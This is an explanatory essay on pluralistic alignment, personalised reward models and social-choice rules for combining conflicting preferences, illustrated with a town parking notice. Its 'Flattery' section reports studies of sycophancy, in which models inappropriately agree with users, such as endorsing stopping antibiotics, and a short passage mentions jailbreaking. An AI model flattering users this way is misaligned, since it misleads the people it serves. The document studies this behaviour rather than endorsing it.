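An AI system can accommodate disagreement without giving each user a separate answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Suppose people ask an assistant whether their town should close its main street to cars, and 60% of residents favour it.

- **Overton pluralism.** The model gives every reasonable answer, either as a set or in one response that combines them. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Every resident would read the case for closing the street and the case against. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.
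- **Steerable pluralism.** The model receives an attribute $a$ from a permitted set $A$, such as a value or a school of thought, and its response faithfully reflects that attribute. A shopkeeper could ask for an answer that puts local trade first.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. Asked 100 times, it would recommend closing the street about 60 times.

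Descriptions serve steerable pluralism, with $c$ in the role of $a$. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also places personalisation under steerable pluralism, and lists personalised reward models among the methods for achieving it.

Separate descriptions help less with Overton pluralism. A user could write "Set out every reasonable view", and a reward model could then favour responses that cover more views. But somebody would still have to decide which views are reasonable, and including too many produces false balance, while including too few leaves people out. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models for different communities and another model to summarise their answers.

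To achieve distributional pluralism, a developer could sample descriptions in proportion to the population and answer each one. The developer would need to know the right shares $q(c)$, and the method is more useful for simulating a survey than for advising a resident.

Ordinary preference training seems to work against distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in the United States, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. After preference training, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. One reason may be the effect calculated earlier, in which reinforcement learning turned a 60/40 split into answers that favoured the majority 98% of the time.

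Steering a model by group can also hide disagreement. Retired nurses differ from one another, so a model told to "answer as a retired nurse would" may fall back on a stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes hide differences among the people they are supposed to represent. Describing what one particular nurse wants avoids this, which is a reason to describe the answers users prefer rather than their identities.

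### Limits on what a user may ask for

Lee and colleagues warn that letting people specify preferences freely may make a model easier to misuse, for example by *jailbreaking* it (getting it to ignore its safety training). As a precaution, they included a harmlessness value in every system message in their training data. On RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test of toxic output, their assistant, Janus, had a toxicity probability of 0.06, compared with 0.11 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.12 for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

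This shows that training on varied preferences doesn't have to make a model more toxic in general. It doesn't test the danger in the warning, which comes from people who write system messages to get harmful answers. They would leave out the harmlessness value, so the protection works only if the model has learned to be harmless without that reminder. Lee and colleagues recommend more safety training and a separate moderation system.

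Kirk and colleagues propose a more general arrangement with three tiers. National or international rules set limits that nobody can change, the provider may add its own restrictions or requirements, and the user's preferences apply within both. For example, a law might forbid instructions for making a weapon, the provider of a homework helper might forbid swearing, and a pupil could ask for short answers with football examples.

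One way to apply the tiers to a reward model is to subtract points when a response breaks a rule. With a 4-point penalty, however, a forbidden response still wins if it scored 5 points above its rival under the user's description before the penalty. Removing forbidden responses before scoring avoids this, but only to the extent that the filter recognises them.

The tiers determine who decides, but not what the limits should be. Sorensen and colleagues call for models that users can steer widely "within an acceptable range", and concede that the choice of permitted attributes may be subjective or arbitrary. A narrow range imposes the provider's values on people who reasonably disagree, while a wide one leaves third parties such as the tenant unprotected.

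### Flattery

A model that knows what a user believes might simply agree with them. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, but *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that they have not clearly separated it from personalisation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only *inappropriate* agreement as sycophancy, where the model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. By this definition, a model can give short answers to somebody who likes them, but it is sycophantic if it tells somebody to stop their antibiotics early because their profile mentions a distrust of doctors.

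One study tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A different user's profile had little effect, so the increase seems to depend on the profile matching the user, not just on having a profile in the prompt.

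All 14 models became more sycophantic, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that user context did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic. So flattery doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of personalisation. The average increase of 6.97 points is not an estimate for everyday use, since both the users and the messages were artificial.

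In that experiment, the assistant read the profile and no reward model was involved. In another, more relevant experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded agreement anyway. The one for supportiveness favoured responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

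A language-model judge then used each rubric to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with these rubrics and 36.9% with rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. It was higher with these rubrics for all 20 values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, inappropriate agreement was higher for some and lower for others.

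A reward model could still take a description such as "Be supportive" as a reason to penalise corrections, though the user probably wants encouragement. "Be supportive, but tell me when I'm wrong" would be safer, and a provider could add the second half to every user's description. Stored profiles create another risk, which *OP-Bench* (2026) tests by giving assistants plausible but false versions of a user's past and checking whether they go along with them.

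### One-sided answers

An accurate answer can still leave out everything the user would rather not hear. Kirk and colleagues fear that personalised models will confirm people's existing views and, across many users, deepen political divisions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) adds that personalisation might make a model both more persuasive and more easily swayed by its user, creating an echo chamber around a single person. It presents this as a possibility that researchers have barely studied. Neither work measures whether personalised assistants have made anyone's politics more extreme.

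Kirk and colleagues partly answer the concern that adapting to a user means taking the user's side. They point out that someone can want examples from their own culture and still value a balanced answer. A description can also ask for the strongest objections to the user's view, and the reward model should then favour responses that include them.

But people who are comfortable hearing only one side have little reason to write such a description. If the answers they get make public debate worse, some of the harm falls on others, as in the tenant's case. A provider could require balance on political questions whatever the description says, but it would be choosing one rule for people who disagree about what balance means.

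## Rules for combining conflicting preferences

Suppose the town council has three drafts of its parking notice, and a reward model that reads descriptions has scored each draft for two groups of residents (the scores are invented):

| Residents | Description | Short draft | Medium draft | Detailed draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 60% | "Keep it short" | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Group B, 40% | "Explain it in detail" | −5 | 0 | 3 |

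The council can send only one draft, so it needs a rule for combining residents' preferences, and sensible rules give different results. A majority vote selects the short draft, because 60% of residents like it best. Choosing the highest average score selects the detailed draft. A rule that protects whichever group fares worse selects the medium draft.

### The rule inside ordinary training

A developer who trains on everybody's pooled labels is also using an aggregation rule, usually without having chosen it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) proved that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. It does not rank them by average utility, which is how much people value each response on average.

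Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose that labels are unlimited and the model can give each response any score. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of labels that prefer response $y$ to response $z$. The loss is at its lowest when, for every $y$,

$$\text{average}_z\; \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) \;=\; \text{average}_z\; P(y \succ z)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

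For the parking notice, a member of group A prefers the short draft to the medium one with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, and a member of group B does so with probability $\sigma(-5) = 0.007$. The pooled share is $0.6 \times 0.88 + 0.4 \times 0.007 = 0.53$. The other pairs work the same way:

| Draft | Beats short | Beats medium | Beats detailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
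| Medium | 0.47 | – | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Detailed | 0.43 | 0.54 | – | 0.49 |

Pooled training would rank the short draft first, even though it has the lowest average score at −0.8, compared with 0 for the medium draft and 0.6 for the detailed one.

The two orders differ because a label records which draft somebody prefers but not by how much. Group B's gap of 8 between the detailed draft and the short one produces nearly the same labels as a gap of 4 would. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, in a simplified setting, pooled training recovers an average of people's utilities weighted by the variance of each person's choices. People who could go either way therefore have the most influence, and people with the strongest preferences have the least.

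Some people defend Borda count because it tends to favour responses that few people rank low, so it often finds a compromise. The usual complaint, which Halpern and colleagues also report, is that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

More awkwardly, the result depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose the council's language model had written 20 nearly identical medium drafts. The short draft would win 53.3% of its comparisons and the detailed one 53.7%, so the detailed draft would come first even though nobody had changed their mind. Language models often produce near-copies. One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide what counts as close.

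Developers can also switch rules by accident. If they replace the labels on each pair with the majority label before training, the model ranks responses by *Copeland's rule*, which orders them by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

The proof also assumes that every response can have its own score. Real reward models share parameters across responses, and they can then violate unanimity by scoring one response higher even when every annotator prefers the other. Halpern and colleagues prove that this happens for some populations, but they do not show that such cases are common.

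### Arrow's theorem

No cleverer voting rule would avoid every problem of this kind. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It turns any collection of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
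- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Borda count breaks the third condition, as the example with near-copies of the medium draft showed. Majority voting breaks the first. Suppose a third of residents rank the drafts short, medium, detailed, another third rank them medium, detailed, short, and the rest rank them detailed, short, medium. Two-thirds then prefer short to medium, two-thirds prefer medium to detailed, and two-thirds prefer detailed to short. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop called a *Condorcet cycle*.

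Arrow's theorem is about rankings. Amartya Sen later showed that its impossibility result also holds for scores, even though they contain more information, if each person's scores have their own zero and unit. A reward model's scores are close to this case.

### Scores as ballots

One can treat each group's row of scores as a numerical ballot, but scores under different descriptions have no common zero. If we add 6 to all of group B's scores, its row becomes 1, 6, 9 and fits the labels equally well.

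The average still selects the detailed draft, because every draft's average rises by the same 2.4. The worst-off rule selects the draft whose lowest group score is highest. The lowest scores have changed from −5, 0 and −1 to 1, 0 and −1, so this rule now selects the short draft, and the council would send a different notice because of a number that has no meaning.

Changing the unit affects the rules differently:

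| Rule | Original scores | Add 6 to B's scores | Halve B's scores | Stretch each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Short | Short | Short | Short |
| Borda | Short | Short | Short | Short |
| Average | Detailed | Detailed | Short | Short |
| Worst-off | Medium | Short | Medium | Medium |

Each rule requires something different from the scores. Majority voting requires only each person's order of preference. Averaging requires a common unit, so that a gap of 1 means the same for everyone. Maximizing the worst-off person's score requires comparable levels, so that two people with a score of 0 are equally well off.

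The Bradley-Terry model supplies a unit, but it measures how consistently a person chooses, not how much they care. A resident who always picks the longer of two draft notices but hardly cares about the choice therefore has more influence on the average than one who badly needs the details but often misjudges which draft has them.

An obvious way to set the zero point is to choose a reference response and give it a score of 0 under every description. In this example, the worst-off rule then selects whichever draft is the reference. If the short draft is the reference, for instance, B's scores become 0, 5, 8 and A's become 0, −2, −3, so the rule selects the short draft. The reference's lowest score is always 0, and another draft can beat it only if both groups prefer that draft. When two groups have opposed preferences, the developer's choice of reference therefore decides the result.

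Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives them all the same zero and unit. It also assumes that the difference between the best and worst draft matters equally to everyone, including a resident who hardly reads the notice. That may be fair for a vote, because it gives each person the same influence, but it is a moral choice that can't be inferred from preference labels.

### Protecting the worst-off

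The argument for the worst-off rule is that averaging and majority rule can both sacrifice a minority's preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts annotators into clusters with similar preferences, trains a reward model for each cluster, and then trains the assistant to maximize the lowest expected reward among the clusters. In tests with artificial groups of users, the method raised win rates over ordinary training by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, while majority groups did no worse.

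That is a large gain for the minority at no visible cost, but the method needs comparable scores, which separate Bradley-Terry models don't provide.

The rule also ignores how many people are in each group. If group B contained one resident in a thousand, the council would still send the medium draft. And although the rule is meant to find common ground, it can alternate between the extremes when an assistant may vary its answers. Sending the short draft 36% of the time and the detailed one 64% of the time gives both groups an expected score of about 0.09, slightly above the 0 that both get from the medium draft.

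Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, treat the worst-off rule as one end of a range. For $N$ people with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, they use

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log\Big(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

The combined reward approaches the lowest reward as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity and the highest as $\alpha$ rises towards infinity. At $\alpha = 0$, it is defined as the average. For the parking notice, the choice changes from the detailed draft to the medium one when $\alpha$ drops below about −0.37.

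Varying $\alpha$ gives rules between the average and the worst-off, which is useful to a developer who finds both too extreme. But every setting except $\alpha = 0$ still requires everybody's rewards to have a common zero. Adding the same number to everybody's rewards leaves the choice unchanged, but at $\alpha = -1$, adding 6 to group B's rewards alone changes the choice from medium to short.

Park and colleagues prove bounds on how much data such a rule needs, but they hardly test the rules. Their main experiment uses choices made by five people who judged summaries of Reddit posts. Separate reward models for each person, and models for two clusters of people, predicted these choices better than a single model trained on everyone's choices. For the aggregation rules, they combined rewards for a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence at five values of $\alpha$ and printed sample outputs.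 These rewards represent qualities of a summary rather than different people's preferences, and sample outputs can't show which value of $\alpha$ would satisfy people who disagree.

Anonymous labels also limit which rules can be applied. If each annotator compares only one pair, a population of indifferent people can produce the same labels as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, with such data, no method can find the response that a more egalitarian rule would select. Two comparisons per person are enough under certain conditions. A reward model that reads descriptions could help because it predicts one person's view of every response, but its accuracy is limited by how well the description captures that person.

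### Recovering the average

Averaging is the most defensible rule if the aim is to do the most good in total, because it accounts for both how many people care and how much. Training on pooled labels can give a different result. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people gain 1 unit from an answer and 30% lose 10, compared with some alternative. The average is −2.3, but about 51% of labels favour the answer, so training favours it too. This would still happen if the minority's loss were a hundred times larger.

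The Sign Estimator changes only the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps growing as $\Delta$ becomes more negative. The Sign Estimator's loss instead depends only on whether $\Delta$ is positive or negative, with a smooth approximation to make training possible.

More than half of the labels favour the response with the higher average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. Following the majority therefore recovers the order of average utilities. A standard model in economics makes a similar symmetry assumption.

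The 70/30 example isn't symmetric. Since 51% of labels favour the harmful answer, the Sign Estimator would rank it higher. It would also select the short parking notice, which a majority prefers to each of the two alternatives. So when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, the method doesn't solve the problem that motivates it.

The researchers tested the method on 200 "digital twins", simulated people each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one of two assistant responses. The researchers fitted a utility function to each twin, averaged the functions, and checked how well different training methods recovered the average from individual choices. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the true and estimated preferences fell from 63° under ordinary training to 41°. The share of pairs ranked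 differently from the true average fell from 12 or 13% (the paper gives both figures) to 8%.

The clustering method from *MaxMin-RLHF*, used without its objective of maximizing reward for the worst-off group, did better than ordinary training when it had two clusters. Three or five clusters did worse than two. The Sign Estimator did best, although it doesn't require data on which choices came from the same person.

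These results are encouraging because the twins weren't chosen to satisfy the symmetry assumption. But the twins were fairly alike, differing by about 10 percentage points on average in their chance of preferring a response. The "true average" also treats consistent choices as strong preferences, so it has the same problem with units.

Researchers measure the harm from this loss of information as *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a rule achieves. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and colleagues for utilities between 0 and 1, where a parameter $\eta$ measures how decisively people's choices follow their utilities. For large $\eta$, the distortion of pooled Bradley-Terry training is at least about $\eta$ and might grow as fast as $\eta^2$. No rule that receives one comparison per person can do better than about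 $\eta/2$, because the labels lack information that the rule would need. Ordinary training can still be much worse than necessary.

### Counting majorities

Majority rules avoid the problem of comparable scores by ignoring the scores. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, build two of them into the training loss, so that a developer can choose a voting rule as one would choose any other setting. One loss imitates Copeland's rule. The other imitates *Kemeny's rule*, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons:

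$$L = \sigma(-\Delta/\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a small positive number. The loss is close to 0 for a pair in the right order and close to 1 for a pair in the wrong order, however wide the gap.

This is the same loss that Aouad and colleagues use in their experiments, apart from a constant and a factor of two. One paper presents it as a way to find the average and the other as a way to count votes. Both descriptions are right when preferences are symmetric, because the majority's order and the average order are then the same. When a minority cares much more than the majority, minimizing the loss still gives the majority's order.

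An and colleagues compared their losses with the Bradley-Terry loss on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options. Their losses came closer to the intended voting rules, while the Bradley-Terry loss often failed to select the option that beat every other by majority vote. The Copeland version was unreliable near ties. The experiments gave each option its own score and involved no language, so they don't show how the losses would work in a real reward model.

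The theory is also firmer for Kemeny than for Copeland. For Copeland, An and colleagues prove that training on a single pair gives the majority's order, and that counting wins by the model's own scores gives a Copeland-style count. These results don't cover the case where one set of scores has to fit majority preferences that form a cycle. The paper's table of properties also appears to contain an error. It lists the Kemeny loss as always selecting an option that beats all others by majority vote, but not as always selecting an option that most people rank first. The second property follows from the first, because an option that most people rank first beats all others by majority vote.

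The main objection to majority rules is moral. If the scores reflect how strongly people feel, group B dislikes the short notice far more than group A likes it, yet a system using a majority rule would send it every time. If the same 60% win on every question, the other 40% never get what they prefer.

When majority preferences form a cycle, no single score per response can represent them. In the example of three equal groups of residents from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, each draft beats the next by a two-thirds majority. To match those majorities, each draft would have to score $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than the next, but the gaps around a cycle must sum to zero. The best the model can do is score all three drafts equally.

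Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from extracting features too coarse to tell responses apart, and the other from disagreements that no set of scores can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can expose more preference cycles and increase the second. On artificial data and on public ratings of jokes and sushi, total excess loss was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

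A reward model can ignore extra features, so adding them can't raise its lowest possible loss. The argument therefore doesn't support using poorer features. In the paper's three-response example, coarse features make two of the responses look identical, and the best a model can do is predict 50% for every pair. That is still the best prediction with full features, so the total loss is the same and is only classified differently. The minimum at a moderate number of features must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting. The useful part of the result is the second term, which measures the error that no better reward model could remove.

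Separate descriptions for the three groups would remove that error, but the cycle comes back when the council has to combine the groups' rankings.

One way to handle a cycle is to choose at random. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the responses so that no other assignment would beat it in an average majority vote. For the three equal groups, each draft gets a one-third chance. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains an assistant towards this target by having it compete against versions of itself, and Halpern and colleagues report that this method achieves the best possible distortion of about $\eta/2$. Random variation may be acceptable for an assistant that answers the same question thousands of times. But a maximal lottery won't help group B in the original example, because the short draft beats both others and is always chosen.

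### Choosing the jury

A developer can also decide openly whose views should count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where groups disagree about the right label. Their system predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a comment. The person using it specifies a jury, for example one with more seats for women because women are frequent targets of abuse. The system fills the seats with annotators from the dataset and combines their predicted labels into a verdict. When practitioners designed their own juries, the verdicts differed from the standard classifier's in 14% of cases.

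A jury has an advantage for toxic comments, where the people harmed may be a small part of the population. An equal vote would give them the same weight as people who have never received such a comment. A jury also makes the weights visible.

But using a jury doesn't settle how to choose its members. If a council seats seven residents from group A and five from group B, the majority will vote for the short notice, and if it reverses those numbers, the majority will vote for the detailed one. The political argument is then about who sits on the jury rather than which notice to send, and fewer people may be aware of it.

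### Exaggeration and lies

Users can benefit from misdescribing their preferences when everyone shares one answer, whereas doing so only gets them a worse answer when each user receives a separate one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences under ordinary training because that training works like a vote.

For Borda count, suppose everyone submits a strict ranking. Truthful rankings give the short draft a score of 0.6, the medium one 0.5 and the detailed one 0.4. If group B pretends to like the medium draft best, that draft's score rises to 0.7 and it wins, which B prefers to the short draft winning. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that somebody will sometimes gain by lying under any rule that selects one winner from people's rankings, if at least three options can win and no one person dictates the result.

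Averaging scores lets people gain influence by exaggerating. If group A's members could double all their scores, the averages would become 0.4 for the short draft and 0 for each of the others, so the short draft would win. With written descriptions, they might do this by replacing "Keep it short" with "I cannot stand long notices". It would take an experiment to find out whether a reward model would widen its score gaps in response. If it did, the average would favour people who write forcefully.

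A rule that protects the worst-off can give a single liar even more power. Park and colleagues describe labellers who divide 100% between two answers according to how much they like each one. One labeller truthfully reports 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second, and everyone else reports 20% and 80%. The rule takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 33% and 67%. If the first labeller falsely reports about 87% and 13%, the result becomes 60% and 40%, which is that labeller's true preference. This works however many other labellers there are. Under a simple average of 100 people, the same lie would move the result by less than 0.3 percentage points.

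To encourage honest reports, Park and colleagues propose charging each labeller for the harm their report does to the others. The charge is the distance between the group result and the other labellers' reports, minus what that distance would have been without that labeller. They prove that honesty is then always the best strategy. The proof assumes that people weigh money against the group result in a fixed way, and the paper's main experiments don't test the payments. Charging labellers for their opinions would also be hard to arrange, though the researchers suggest that a government could do it through taxes, or a company through reduced pay.

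A developer could at least measure how much a lie would gain. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe how researchers who train auction systems do this. They define *regret* as the most that a participant could gain by misreporting:

$$\text{regret}_i = \max_{\text{lies}} u_i(\text{lie}) - u_i(\text{truth})$$

For group B under Borda count, the lie above replaces an outcome worth −5 with one worth 0, so the regret is at least 5. Computing regret requires finding the best lie, and An and Du warn that a weak search can miss it and make a system look safer than it is. Free text would make the search harder because the possible lies include anything somebody could write.

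### Combining the texts

All of these rules choose among existing responses. A council could instead combine the descriptions and write a new response, such as a notice that states the rule in one line and puts the details underneath. Suppose group A would score this notice 1 and group B would score it 2. Its average score of 1.4 and its lowest score of 1 would both be higher than those of any earlier draft, and it would also win a Borda count of the groups' rankings. The short draft would still win only under a straight majority vote.

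In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built a system that works this way for political and moral questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich:

1. People in a small group each write down their opinion.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters writes several candidate statements that the group might agree on.
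3. A reward model reads one person's opinion and a candidate, and predicts how much that person would like it.
4. An aggregation rule combines the predictions and selects a statement.

Participants preferred the resulting statements to those from a language model that was only prompted in more than 70% of comparisons, and to the best opinion written by a group member in more than 65%. The system also did better than a version without the final selection step, so the reward model and the rule seem to contribute something. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement, which is good evidence that the statements reflected what people had written rather than just pleasant generalities.

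*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the *Habermas Machine*, which adds a second round. Members write criticisms of the first group statement, and the system uses them to revise it. To select a statement, the system predicts how each member would rank the candidates and combines the rankings by the *Schulze method*, a majority rule that can resolve cycles. This method uses only rankings, so it doesn't need a common zero or unit.

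The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussions. The revised statements also gave weight to members who had disagreed with the majority.

A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. Members exchange texts through the machine without talking to one another, so they miss much of what people value in a discussion, such as hearing why somebody feels strongly.

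People can also agree on wording but disagree about what it means. Both groups of residents might accept "The notice should contain as much detail as necessary" and still disagree about how much detail is necessary. A merged description is useful to a reward model only if it still determines which draft is better. Some conflicts also have no good compromise, such as one between a landlord who wants to frighten a tenant and the tenant who wants to stay.

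### Tests on rewards that read descriptions

None of the papers on training losses tests its rule on a reward model that reads free-form descriptions. Aouad and colleagues have detailed texts about their simulated people but use them only to generate choices, not as input to the reward model. *MaxMin-RLHF* infers clusters from labels. Park and colleagues fit separate parameters for each person, and An and colleagues use artificial preferences with no text.

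There appears to be no published comparison of the average, the worst-off rule and majority vote for descriptions such as "Keep it short" and "Explain it in detail". The two systems for writing group statements come closest, since their reward models read something each person has written and an aggregation rule then combines the predictions. But that text is an opinion about the question, not a description of what a good answer should be like. The main comparisons are also with other ways of producing a statement, so they are better evidence about the whole system than about which rule serves people best.
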